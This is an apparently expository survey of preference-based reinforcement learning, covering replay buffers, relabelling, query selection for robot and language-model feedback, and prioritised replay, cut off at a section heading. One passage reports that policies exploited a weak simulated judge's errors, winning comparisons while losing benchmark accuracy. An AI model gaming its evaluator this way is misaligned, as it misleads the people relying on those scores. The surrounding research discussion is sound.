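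Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation*, address this with a method called SEER. It keeps PEBBLE's rescoring and adds a second, more cautious estimate of value:

$$\hat Q(s,a) \leftarrow \sum_{s'} \hat p(s'\mid s,a)\Big[\hat r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a' \in A(s')} \hat Q(s',a')\Big]$$

The set $A(s')$ contains only actions that the buffer records in situation $s'$, and $\hat p$ is the share of recorded attempts that led to $s'$. In the example, the target becomes 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95. A penalty during training then pulls the policy towards actions with high values under this cautious estimate. For robots with continuous movements, where the same action rarely repeats, a separate network approximates the estimate.

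Bai and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, the cautious estimate converges to a value no higher than the one ordinary learning would reach, and that the two values are equal once the buffer covers every possibility. But if the reward model's output $\hat r$ is too high, both estimates will be too high.

SEER also tries to make the reward model less extreme by softening its labels. When a label gives the teacher's choice a probability of exactly 1, training keeps pushing the two clips' scores apart, because the Bradley–Terry formula reaches 1 only when the difference is infinite. SEER lowers the label to $1-\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 0.05, training stops pushing the scores apart at a difference of about 2.9.

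With a scripted teacher and results averaged over five runs, SEER outperformed PEBBLE on most tasks. With 100 queries on Cheetah, it reached 96% of the best performance. On a simulated construction task, it overtook PEBBLE's average performance with 30% of the samples, which reduces the behaviour generated but not the number of queries. SEER and PEBBLE use different base algorithms, so comparing SEER with and without its penalty is more informative. The penalty improved performance on Cheetah and Quadruped. On Cheetah, Bai and colleagues also compared the critic's predictions for 10,000 situations with the rewards the policy later collected, and found that the penalty greatly reduced overestimation.

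A developer can also fill gaps in the buffer with synthetic experience. A generative model trained on the stored steps produces new combinations of situation, action and next situation. The current reward model scores these just as it scores recorded steps, and rescores them after each refit. If the generator doubles a buffer of 10,000 steps, the critic has twice as many examples to train on without more teacher queries or robot movement. The developer still has to train the generator and run the reward model on more steps.

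Synthetic steps contain no new information about what the teacher wants, and they can make the critic less accurate in two ways. The generator may produce outcomes that would never occur in the real environment, and the reward model may give unreliable scores to situations unlike any the teacher has judged. Muslimani and Taylor found that the policy's final performance was significantly worse when they pretrained the reward model on 50,000 sets of random numbers instead of 50,000 recorded steps, which suggests that realism matters. This is an extreme case, because a trained generator would produce far more plausible steps.

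### Hindsight relabelling changes the task

Researchers often call rescoring "relabelling", a word they also use for a different technique, hindsight relabelling. Rescoring updates the estimate of how well a step served the same task, whereas hindsight relabelling changes the task attached to the step. For example, if a robot arm should push a block to point A but leaves it at point B, the trainer stores the attempt again as a success at reaching B. This is sound because success means ending up close to whichever point is the goal, and B could have been the goal.

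Some researchers have extended hindsight relabelling to policies that balance several objectives. Such a policy receives weights to follow, for instance 0.7 for speed and 0.3 for saving energy. Researchers call these weights a preference, although they are unrelated to a teacher's comparisons of clips. Relabelling replaces the requested weights with the balance the robot achieved.

Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, tested hindsight relabelling with four algorithms on nine simulated control tasks. Relabelling made performance worse in 19 of the 36 combinations of algorithm and task, better in one, and had no clear effect in the other 16. In the worst case, average performance fell by about four standard deviations. The simulator supplied the reward for each objective, so the experiments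 didn't involve human feedback or a learned reward model.

The balance a robot achieves is a poor substitute for a requested one because the robot may not have been aiming for that result. A hopping robot that falls over after a short shuffle has achieved some mixture of speed and energy use, but that mixture reveals little about how to hop fast or economically. If most attempts end like this, the critic keeps training on the same narrow range of weights and gets worse at the rest. Bonin and colleagues call this preference coverage collapse. They found that in the harmed combinations, the relabelled policy achieved less than 90% of the baseline's value for an average of 69% of possible weightings.

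In 34 of the 36 combinations, the critic's errors were smaller on relabelled steps than on ordinary ones, so noisy relabels do not explain the damage. The critic was learning the achieved weights well and neglecting the others. The amount of relabelling mattered more. On one hopping task, relabelling all of the steps lowered performance by about 3.5 standard deviations, while relabelling half of them did no measurable harm.

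Bonin and colleagues therefore store a weighted average of the requested and achieved weights, with three quarters from the request and one quarter from the achieved weights. If the request was 0.7 for speed and 0.3 for energy, and the robot achieved 1 and 0, the stored weights become 0.775 and 0.225. With this fixed mixture, 16 of the 19 harmed combinations returned to the baseline's level, and the average share of neglected weightings in the harmed group fell from 69% to 6%. The one combination that had benefited from relabelling improved further, but one that relabelling had not affected got worse.

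## Choosing which past behaviour to show the teacher

PEBBLE and the methods built on it take the pairs of clips that the teacher compares from stored episodes, so the replay buffer supplies queries as well as training data. Choosing these pairs well can directly reduce the number of human labels needed, since one informative answer may replace several less informative ones.

### Three selection rules

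A buffer of 100 episodes, each 1,000 steps long, contains about 95,000 overlapping clips of 50 steps and some 4.5 billion possible pairs. The software can't assess them all, so it draws a batch of pairs at random and chooses among those. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark from the group behind PEBBLE, compare several rules for this choice, of which three are common:

- Uniform sampling sends the teacher random pairs.
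- Disagreement sampling uses an ensemble, a set of reward models that start from different random weights. It picks the pairs on which their predicted probabilities vary most.
- Entropy sampling uses a single predicted probability $p$ that the teacher will prefer the first clip. It picks the pairs with the highest entropy, $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, which is 1 bit when $p$ is 0.5 and falls to 0 as the prediction becomes certain.

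Suppose one clip shows a four-legged robot running fast but stumbling, and the other shows it walking slowly and steadily. Three reward models score the clips. The first scores the running clip 2 points higher, the second scores the clips equally, and the third scores the running clip 2 points lower. Their predicted probabilities that the teacher will prefer the running clip are 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12. The variance is 0.097, so disagreement sampling would probably choose this pair. The entropy of the prediction is 1 bit for the second model but 0.53 bits for each of the others. Uniform sampling doesn't use any of these numbers.

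After more labels, all three models might predict 0.50. Disagreement sampling would then drop the pair because the variance is zero, but entropy sampling would still choose it because the entropy is 1 bit. The two rules differ most on pairs like this, where all the models predict a near tie.

A nearly tied pair may still be worth a query. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) bases its selection method on the intuition that such pairs are the most ambiguous and therefore the most informative. Lee and colleagues found some support for this on the Quadruped task, using 2,000 queries to a scripted teacher that could declare a tie. Disagreement and entropy sampling received more ties than the other selection rules but produced better policies.

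PEBBLE's own tests showed no such gains on Walker or Cheetah. A rule that spread its queries widely over the available clips did no better than uniform sampling on Quadruped and took longer to run.

### Questions about behaviour the policy no longer shows

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the weak results to where the chosen clips come from. A query can improve the reward model's overall accuracy but cover situations that the current policy rarely visits, so the policy benefits little from the answer.

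They demonstrate this with a point that moves on a plane. It starts at (1, 1) and has to reach (10, 10), moving at most one unit along each axis per step, so the best route takes nine steps. A script answered only eight queries in total, each comparing clips of five steps. With uniform or disagreement sampling, most of PEBBLE's queries covered parts of the plane outside the policy's current routes. The policy learned faster when the queries used the latest clips instead.

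The same pattern appeared on Walker and Cheetah. Hu and colleagues measured how probable the queried clips were under the current policy. PEBBLE's clips had low probabilities, and restricting queries to recent behaviour raised both the probabilities and the policy's performance. They conclude that misalignment between the queries and the current policy is the key cause of wasted feedback. The experiment supports this but doesn't fully separate misalignment from other causes, because recent clips usually also show better behaviour than old ones, and comparisons between two good attempts may be more useful for other reasons.

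A simple bound shows why accuracy near the current policy matters. If $\epsilon$ is the reward model's average error in the situations the policy visits, and $\alpha$ is the critic's own average error there, then

$$\text{average error in the policy's estimated value} \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

Dividing by $1-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, accounts for scoring errors adding up over many steps. Errors in situations the policy never visits don't affect the bound. But the bound covers only the current policy's value, so a trainer can't use it to determine whether a better policy exists.

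On-policy methods largely avoid this problem because they take their clips from fresh trajectories. With a replay buffer, queries can include behaviour that the policy stopped producing long ago.

### Querying and replaying recent behaviour

Hu and colleagues call their remedy query-policy alignment, or QPA. It changes PEBBLE in three ways:

1. The software takes query clips from the latest 10 episodes on most tasks, whereas the PEBBLE setup it builds on uses the latest 100. It picks pairs at random, so it needs only one reward model instead of an ensemble of three.
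2. Each labelled pair yields 20 shorter pairs with the same label. This gives the reward model more training examples without another query, although the teacher's verdict on a whole clip may not hold for every part of it.
3. Half of each training batch for the policy and critic comes from the whole buffer and half from the recent episodes. After the teacher has answered the last query, training returns to uniform replay.

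In a buffer of 200 episodes, this hybrid replay draws each step from the latest 10 episodes about 21 times as often as each older step. The older half of the batch keeps some of the variety and sample efficiency that make off-policy training attractive. QPA still rescores the whole buffer whenever the reward model changes, but with one network instead of three.

The main experiments cover six locomotion tasks and three robot-arm tasks, with a script as the teacher and five runs per result. The table shows average final performance on some of these tasks. SURF extends PEBBLE by using the reward model's confident predictions as labels for extra pairs. The last column shows SAC, the learning algorithm all these methods use, trained directly on the true reward.

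| Task | Scripted queries | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Walker, walking | 60 | 205 | 544 | 672 | 949 |
| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Walker, walking | 150 | 571 | 830 | 862 | 949 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped, running | 600 | 167 | 342 | 404 | 660 |
| Quadruped, running | 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |
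| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Arm, unlocking a door | 2,000 | 74% | 51% | 80% | 100% |
| Arm, opening a drawer | 3,000 | 58% | 47% | 65% | 92% |

The results at several budgets allow a rough estimate of the saving ratio, which is the number of queries a baseline needs divided by the number QPA needs to reach the same score. On the walking task, QPA did better with 60 queries than PEBBLE did with 150, so the ratio is at least 2.5 for a target score of 571. On Quadruped, QPA with 600 queries nearly matched PEBBLE with 1,000, a ratio of about 1.7. The ratio is lower against SURF, which needed 150 queries to reach 830 on the walking task. QPA would need between 100 and 150, so the ratio at that target is between 1 and 1.5.

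These ratios are imprecise because individual runs varied widely. On the door-unlocking task, QPA succeeded 6 percentage points more often than PEBBLE, but this gain could easily be due to chance because both had standard deviations of about 38 points across runs.

QPA also changes several things at once, so Hu and colleagues added its components to PEBBLE one by one. Restricting queries to recent behaviour improved the final results, and combining this with hybrid replay was essential to QPA's performance. Hybrid replay alone gave a slight improvement on some tasks, and the shorter clips helped in most cases. In a separate test, drawing every batch from the whole buffer made QPA worse, while taking 80% of each batch from recent episodes worked about as well as taking half. Neither query selection nor replay alone therefore accounts for the full gain over PEBBLE.

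### What recent clips can miss

A teacher who sees only recent clips can't correct the reward model when it underrates good behaviour that the policy tried once and dropped. For example, a robot might gallop briefly early in training, receive a low score from an inaccurate reward model, and settle into a slow trot. Rescoring the buffer is unlikely to fix this unless the reward model learns from later labels that galloping is good. If the software asks only about recent episodes, the teacher may never see the gallop again.

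When Hu and colleagues took 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole buffer, performance declined on the locomotion tasks. They argue that such queries include good behaviour only by chance, and that the policy should discover it through its own exploration. Consistent with this, QPA performed worse when they removed SAC's reward for unpredictable actions.

This is good evidence against using scarce queries on random old clips, but weaker evidence against asking about old clips at all. A rule could instead search the buffer for the few clips that might be unusually good, such as those with high but uncertain scores. This would make more sense in a buffer that contains expert demonstrations than in one filled with a beginner's failed attempts.

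If the software chooses clips from only the last few episodes, they may be so similar that the teacher's answer adds little. But a window of 50 episodes was too wide to improve performance on the Quadruped running task. A window of 10 worked well on most tasks, but Hu and colleagues used 30 or 60 for the robot arm.

### Teachers who make mistakes

In most of the results above, including all those for QPA, the script picks the clip with the higher true reward, however small the difference. People are less consistent. Lee and colleagues therefore built five imperfect teachers, each with a single departure from the perfect script:

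| Simulated teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Noisy | Follows the Bradley–Terry formula, so it errs mostly on close pairs |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, whatever the pair |
| Skipping | Refuses to compare two clips if both are very poor |
| Undecided | Declares a tie when the rewards are close |
| Short-sighted | Gives each step 10% less weight than the step after it |

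The noisy teacher chooses the worse clip 38% of the time when the true rewards differ by 0.5, and 5% of the time when they differ by 3. The short-sighted teacher puts about two thirds of its weight on the last ten steps of a 50-step clip. The threshold for skipping and ties rises with the policy's performance, so a clip that seemed acceptable early in training may later count as poor.

PEBBLE and the PPO-based method worked fairly well with perfect, skipping and undecided teachers, but often performed poorly when the teacher gave wrong answers. On Quadruped, skipped queries and ties were even more useful than forced choices, perhaps because making a scripted teacher pick a winner between two nearly equal clips can exaggerate a trivial difference. Softening the labels to allow for errors, much as Christiano and colleagues had done, helped only marginally with the mistaken teacher.

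Real people may differ from these scripts in more complicated ways. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, criticise the benchmark because its simulated errors are based on neither human data nor research on cognitive biases. None of the five simulated teachers gets tired, whereas Lindner and El-Assady point out that a person's feedback changes with fatigue and learning, and also depends on their expertise and the setting.

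Hu and colleagues ran a small test in which two people gave 100 preferences for the running Cheetah, and QPA again learned more from them than PEBBLE did. The movement also looked more natural than when the labels came from the script, which rewarded only forward speed and so rated a robot sliding along on its back above one standing still. But this was one task, and the research team supplied the labels. The two people could also skip difficult pairs without using up the budget of 100. Since clips from the same few episodes tend to look alike, QPA might save labels but make people watch and skip more pairs.

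Savings measured with a scripted teacher that never errs are likely to be too optimistic for rules that seek out close pairs, because the script answers these questions as reliably as any others, while a person may be almost guessing. If the reward model considers a pair even, a perfectly reliable answer supplies 1 bit of information, an answer with a 10% chance of error supplies 0.53 bits, and one with a 30% chance supplies 0.12. If a selection rule leads to pairs on which people err 30% instead of 10% of the time, they must answer about four and a half times as many even-odds questions to supply the same information, which could cancel a twofold or threefold saving. Errors that are equally likely on all pairs affect the saving ratio less, because the baseline also needs more queries.

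### Choosing pairs of answers for language models

For a language model, a query usually consists of two answers to the same prompt. The software can generate new answers for each query, so it doesn't have to search a buffer of old ones.

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), a small Gemini model wrote 100 candidate answers to each prompt, and a selection rule chose two to show the teacher. A reward model built on a much larger Gemini model and trained on human preferences simulated the teacher. After every 32 queries, the new labels entered a first-in-first-out buffer of up to 3,200 labels, and a small reward model trained on random batches from the buffer. That small model then guided the next choice of answers.

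Dwaracherla and colleagues compared four rules for choosing which two answers to show the teacher. Passive selection picks two answers at random. Boltzmann exploration favours answers with high predicted scores but doesn't account for uncertainty. Infomax, like disagreement sampling, chooses the pair on which an ensemble's predictions vary most. Double Thompson sampling picks a random ensemble member and takes the answer it scores highest, then repeats this until it has a different second answer, so both answers have some chance of being the best.

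Double Thompson sampling performed best, needing about a tenth as many queries to reach the level that passive selection reached with 30,000. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind, possibly because it kept selecting answers that earlier feedback had shown to be poor. This resembles the misalignment in robot training, where a query reduces uncertainty that matters little for what the policy should do.

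The tenfold saving comes from selecting queries. Every rule, including passive selection, had the same kind of label buffer, so reusing old labels can't explain the difference between the rules. The experiment also didn't replay trajectories to train a policy. The language model stayed fixed, and the final system generated 100 answers and returned the one with the highest predicted score.

Selection also replaces some of the labelling work with generation. Passive selection needs two answers per query, or 60,000 for 30,000 queries. Double Thompson sampling with 3,000 queries and 100 candidates per query needs 300,000. It uses nine tenths fewer labels but generates five times as many answers. This is worthwhile if people do the judging, but much less so if the judge is a reward model that takes little compute.

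*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, trained the language model as well. For each prompt, the method generated 16 candidates from the current policy and chose the pair on which 100 small networks disagreed most. It updated the reward model and the policy after each batch of 64 queries. With fewer than 20,000 simulated labels, it matched a baseline that used 200,000.

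That ratio combines several improvements. The baseline collected all its labels on answers from the starting model, while the new method kept collecting them on answers from the current model. A version with the same continual updates but randomly chosen pairs also did much better than the baseline, and informed selection improved it further. Asghari and colleagues say that earlier studies of active selection reported savings of two to five times on a narrower range of prompts. The figure of 1,000 is a projection for a million labels, and it relies on extending the baseline's curve to a billion labels, 5,000 times as many as the experiment used.

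Selection can also help when a developer builds a dataset for later training. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) generated answers from 30 open models and asked a large language model to judge selected pairs. Their method matched or exceeded the results of static selection with as little as one sixth of the labelled data. The best rules chose pairs with a large expected gap in quality, which is almost the opposite of choosing near-ties. Clear contrasts may be better examples for training a policy, even though close comparisons can refine a reward model's ranking. No human answered the queries, so the method reduced calls to the judge model, and it still required 30 generated answers for each prompt.

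*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that active selection brought little or no consistent improvement in win rate over random pairs, across models with up to 7 billion parameters. The experiments used online direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The selection rule first chose prompts on which the policy was uncertain, then pairs of answers with a large difference in the scores implied by the policy's own probabilities. Each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long as with random pairs.

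The exception was a 2-billion-parameter model trained to be harmless. With random pairs and a safety-specific judge, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points, with wide variation between runs, while active selection kept it almost unchanged. Active selection seems to have prevented occasional collapses in accuracy without making each label more useful.

The findings may conflict because the methods measure uncertainty differently. Dwaracherla and colleagues and Asghari and colleagues used ensembles to estimate what the reward model didn't know, and the earlier study found that rules without such estimates did much worse. Oh and colleagues tested only one rule, without an ensemble. They also used about 10,000 examples per setting, far fewer than the 200,000 prompts in the larger experiment. Asghari and colleagues' own attempts to train without a reward model were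 not competitive.

The large savings also call for caution because, in both Gemini-based studies, the same simulator supplied the training labels and judged the final answers. A policy could therefore score well by exploiting the simulator's errors. Oh and colleagues saw this kind of failure with a weak judge. Their policies often beat the starting model in more than 90% of comparisons while their accuracy on general benchmarks dropped by more than 10 points. A much stronger simulator makes this failure less likely, but only human evaluation can establish how many human labels the method saves.

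## Prioritised sampling and the errors it selects

Prioritised sampling determines which stored behaviour the policy trains on again. It comes later in the loop than active query selection, which determines which behaviour a teacher judges. Prioritised sampling does not directly change the number of queries, so it saves feedback only if the policy reaches its target sooner. It also affects which scoring errors the policy learns from, because extreme scores are often partly due to error.

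### Drawing by priority

Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, developed the standard method for deep Q-networks that play Atari games. Their buffer holds single steps, but the same formulas work for whole trajectories. Each entry $i$ has a priority $p_i$, and the trainer draws it with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ controls how strongly the priorities affect sampling. At $\alpha = 0$ every entry is equally likely to be sampled, and at $\alpha = 1$ an entry's sampling probability is proportional to its priority.

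Uneven drawing distorts any average over the buffer. To compensate, the trainer multiplies the update from each drawn entry by a weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{w_{\max}}\left(\frac{1}{N\,P(i)}\right)^{\beta}$$

where $N$ is the number of entries and $w_{\max}$ is the largest value of the bracketed term, raised to $\beta$, in the buffer. The exponent $\beta$ sets how much of the distortion the weights remove, from none at 0 to all of it at 1. Dividing by $w_{\max}$ means that the weights only ever shrink an update.

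Take a buffer of four entries with priorities 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and set $\alpha$ to 0.6:

| Priority | Probability | Weight, $\beta=0.4$ | Weight, $\beta=1$ | Probability × weight, $\beta=1$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.073 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.073 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.073 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 1 | 1 | 0.073 |

The highest priority is 20 times the lowest, but the exponent reduces the ratio of their probabilities to 6. In the last column all the entries are equal, so with full correction each one has the same influence on average. If $g_i$ is the update from entry $i$, then for any buffer

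$$\sum_i P(i)\,w_i\,g_i = \frac{1}{w_{\max}}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_i g_i$$

This is the uniform average times a constant, here 0.29, which works like a lower learning rate.

After full correction, prioritising changes only the variance of the updates. Suppose each of the four updates is a single number equal to its priority, so their average is 0.9. A uniform draw estimates that average with a variance of 0.505. A prioritised draw, corrected but not yet divided by $w_{\max}$, has a variance of 0.059. Swapping the priorities of the first and last entries, while keeping their updates the same, would raise that variance to 2.9. Prioritising makes the estimate more precise when the priorities match the sizes of the updates, and less precise when they are badly wrong.

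Schaul and colleagues applied only part of the correction for most of training, raising $\beta$ from 0.4 at the start to 1 at the end. They hypothesised that a small bias matters little while the policy and its value estimates are still changing quickly.

Some methods, including one for image generators, replay only the $k$ entries with the highest scores. Reweighting these entries can't recover what the excluded ones would have contributed, because the excluded entries have a probability of zero and the formula would divide by it. If a trainer keeps the top two of the four entries, the average update is 1.5 instead of 0.9.

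### What to use as a priority

Ideally, the priority would measure how much the policy or critic can still learn from an entry. Nobody can observe that directly, so trainers use a substitute.

| Priority signal | What it favours | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal-difference (TD) error | Steps whose outcome the critic predicted badly | Random outcomes look like unlearned ones |
| Absolute advantage | Outputs far better or worse than expected | Large scoring errors also get a high priority |
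| Reward size | Scores far from zero | The zero point may be arbitrary |
| Trajectory return | Whole attempts with a high total reward | Long or lucky attempts rank too high |
| Uncertainty | Entries on which several critics disagree, or agree | It needs several critics |

Schaul and colleagues prioritised steps by TD error, the gap between the critic's prediction for a step and the target calculated from what followed. If the critic predicts 5, the reward is 1 and the next situation is valued at 6, then with a discount factor of 0.99 the target is 6.94 and the error is 1.94. New steps get the highest priority in the buffer, so they are likely to be replayed soon. The trainer recalculates a step's error only when it replays that step, so most priorities are somewhat out of date.

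GRPO has no critic and therefore no TD error to set priorities. For such algorithms, Ma, Zeng and colleagues propose using reward size instead, and for those with a critic, absolute advantage (*Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). In both cases, they lower a trajectory's priority as it ages. Reward size is a questionable choice with a reward model trained on comparisons, because the absolute level of its scores has no meaning. Two answers with scores of 12 and 11 would have nearly equal priorities, but subtracting 11 from every score would cut the second answer's priority to almost zero. With a checker that gives right answers 1 and wrong answers 0, wrong answers would hardly ever be replayed.

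Absolute advantage avoids this problem because it measures scores against a baseline. In a GRPO group of four answers, one of them correct, the correct answer gets a priority of 1.73 and each wrong one gets 0.58. If all the answers in a group have the same score, their priority is zero.

Fatemi (*Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training*, 2026) applies the same reasoning to problems instead of answers. If a model solves a problem in a fraction $p$ of its attempts, the average squared advantage across those attempts, before any division by the standard deviation, is $p(1-p)$. This is largest at $p=0.5$ and zero when the model always succeeds or always fails. Fatemi uses this value as the problem's priority. The method replays prompts but generates new answers each time, so it still needs a checker call for every answer.

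In a small test with a 7-billion-parameter model and 1,000 mathematics problems, this schedule nearly always did better than random order over 250 training steps. Fatemi also warns that prioritising makes the average update larger, so a learning rate tuned for uniform sampling may be too high. Schaul and colleagues had cut their learning rate by a factor of four.

### Ranking whole trajectories

In *A Trajectory Perspective on the Role of Data Sampling Techniques*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2024) assign priorities to complete robot episodes. They study offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed dataset without collecting new data. The trainer ranks the trajectories and samples each with probability proportional to 1 divided by its rank. With four trajectories, the probabilities are 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%, however far apart their scores are. It then processes each sampled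 trajectory from the last step to the first, so that a reward at the end reaches the earlier steps quickly.

Liu and colleagues compared 13 ways of prioritising trajectories. Total return unfairly favours long episodes, so they also tried the average reward over all steps and over the best quarter of steps. Both averages sped up learning, as did favouring trajectories with low uncertainty. The largest improvement exceeded 25%, but it was the best result across all 13 priorities and several kinds of dataset, so part of it may be due to chance.

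The finding about uncertainty seems to contradict a common reason for prioritising, which is to train more on data where the critic is least certain. In an earlier version of the work, *Prioritized Trajectory Replay* (2023), Liu and colleagues explain why they expected high-uncertainty trajectories to work badly. With a fixed dataset, errors from uncertain data build up, and no new experience corrects them. Freezing a reward model before policy training creates a partly similar situation, since the policy can produce new answers but there are no new human labels to show which scores are wrong.

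### Results for and against prioritising

The best-known evidence for prioritised replay comes from Atari games, where Schaul and colleagues compared it with uniform replay using the same buffer size and the same number of gradient steps per new game step. Prioritising improved the score of a deep Q-network in 41 of 49 games. The median score rose from 48% to 106%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. With a stronger baseline and 57 games, the median rose from 111% to 128%.

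The prioritised versions reached the stronger baseline's median performance in 38% or 47% as many game steps, depending on how they calculated priorities. The game supplied the reward, so this is a saving in generated experience, not in feedback. Schaul and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and the starting value of $\beta$ by testing on eight of the games.

*VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) also found clear gains from prioritised replay. Prioritising by TD error reached a success rate of 0.76 on a task with a locked door, against 0.20 for uniform replay, and 0.62 against 0.44 on a second task, with five runs each. Priorities from a vision-language model did better still, at 1.00 and 0.88. This version learns faster, but the trainer has to run the extra model on stored experience.

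On simulated robots, however, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020), in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, found no benefit from adding standard prioritised replay to TD3, an off-policy algorithm similar to SAC. Over ten runs per task, the average score on the hardest task, a running humanoid, fell from 6,438 to 5,629. *Enhancing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients on Continuous Control Tasks* (2025) reports that agents using standard prioritised replay failed to learn two other simulated control tasks at all. Learning became stable when the policy and the critic trained on separate batches, whether or not the critic's batches were prioritised. Steps that help to correct a critic may therefore be poor training data for a policy.

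Panahi, Patterson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization*, looked for the cause using a chain of 50 positions with a reward only at the far end. This should suit prioritising, because information about the reward has to pass back one position at a time. Prioritised replay learned faster when the task was only to estimate the value of each position under random movement. But when a neural network replaced the table of values, the errors of its simplest version rose sharply early in training.

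This probably happened because the network replayed the rewarded step so often that it overestimated neighbouring positions too. Those overestimates produced new errors, which led to more replay. Less frequent updates to the copy of the network that supplies the targets reduced the spike but also slowed the spread of correct values.

The advantage disappeared when the policy chose its own movements. On four other small control tasks, with 100 runs per method, no prioritised version beat uniform replay.

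### Prioritising as a changed loss

Fujimoto and colleagues explain part of this mixed record by showing that any prioritised sampling rule with one loss function has the same expected gradient as uniform sampling with a different loss function. This holds because drawing an entry twice as often has the same average effect as drawing it at the normal rate and doubling its update.

For a step with TD error $\delta$, squared-error training makes an update proportional to $\delta$, while absolute-error training makes an update of fixed size in the same direction. Suppose two steps have errors of 2 and 0.5. Uniform sampling with squared error draws both steps equally often and makes the first update four times as large. Sampling in proportion to $|\delta|$ with absolute error draws the first step four times as often and makes updates of equal size. The expected update has the same direction in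 both cases, and Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the second method has the lowest variance of all methods with this expected gradient.

Standard prioritised replay usually combines uneven sampling with squared error, which counts large errors twice over. The combination amounts to uniform training on

$$|\delta|^{\,2+\alpha-\alpha\beta}$$

With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.4$, the exponent is 2.36. It returns to 2 when $\beta$ reaches 1.

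An exponent other than 2 changes what the critic learns. Suppose the same action in the same situation led to targets of 0, 0, 0 and 10. Squared error is smallest at their mean, 2.5, which is the correct estimate of the expected value. The rare high target pulls the best-fitting estimate up to about 3.1 with an exponent of 2.36, and to about 3.7 with $\alpha=1$ and no correction.

To separate the effect of sampling from that of the loss, Fujimoto and colleagues built a corrected prioritised method and a uniform method with the same expected gradient. The two performed about equally well on the robot tasks. On the humanoid, the prioritised method scored 7,856 and the uniform method 8,266, both clearly above plain TD3. The improvement there came from the changed loss and did not require prioritised sampling. In ten Atari games, however, the corrected prioritised method beat standard prioritised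 replay in nine, while the uniform method did worse than the standard method in six. Sampling itself seems to matter more in games, where rewards are often rare.

A comparison between prioritised and uniform replay can therefore mix two effects, even when both use the same number of gradient steps. Adding a uniform baseline trained with the equivalent loss separates them.

### How noisy scores bias the selection

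All the formulas so far take the priorities at face value. In RLHF, an advantage comes from a score that may be wrong. Write the observed advantage $a$ as the sum of a true signal $s$ and a scoring error $n$, both normally distributed around zero and independent of each other, with variances $\sigma_s^2$ and $\sigma_n^2$. For normal variables, the expected error given the observed advantage is the covariance of $n$ and $a$ divided by the variance of $a$, times $a$. The covariance is $\sigma_n^2$, because $s$ and $n$ are independent, so

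$$\mathbb{E}[\,n \mid a\,] = \frac{\sigma_n^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_n^2}\;a$$

If the noise has half the variance of the signal, it accounts on average for 0.5/1.5, or one third, of an observed advantage. An output with an observed advantage of 3 then has an average true advantage of 2, so it is overrated by 1. An output at −3 is underrated by the same amount.

Uniform replay contains these errors too, but most of its draws have modest advantages and so modest expected errors. Sampling in proportion to $|a|$ multiplies the average size of the advantage per draw by $\pi/2$, about 1.57. The expected error and the signal both grow by the same factor, so the noise share stays at one third.

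That share rises when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose the signal variance is 2 for all outputs, but the noise variance is 1 for half of them and 6 for the other half, which are of an unfamiliar kind that the reward model scores less accurately. The observed advantages of the unfamiliar outputs are more spread out, so the trainer draws them 1.6 times as often as the others, although their observed advantages are three quarters error on average.

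Automatic checkers produce a similar effect, even without assuming normal distributions. If a checker accepts 1% of wrong answers and the model solves a hard problem 1% of the time, about half of the accepted answers to that problem are wrong. In a group of 64 with a single accepted answer, that answer has an advantage of 7.9. On an easy problem with a 90% success rate, a correct answer has an advantage of about 0.33, and almost no accepted answers are wrong. With $\alpha=0.6$, the trainer would draw the doubtful answer to the hard problem nearly seven times as often as a reliable answer to the easy one.

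Replay then repeats the scoring error. If that error has a standard deviation of 1 and the trainer uses one output five times, the average error over those five uses still has a standard deviation of 1. Over five fresh outputs with independent errors, the standard deviation would be 0.45. The fresh outputs need five judgements instead of one, so replay saves four queries but loses the averaging that would have reduced the noise.

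The correcting weights don't solve this, because even with $\beta=1$ they restore the average over the stored scores, errors included. A second judgement of the most replayed outputs would help more. If its error is independent of the first and the trainer averages the two, the noise share in the example falls from one third to one fifth. Judging the top tenth of the buffer again adds 10% to the number of queries. A deterministic reward model gives no such benefit, because querying it again reproduces the error.

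### Separating noise from what the critic can learn

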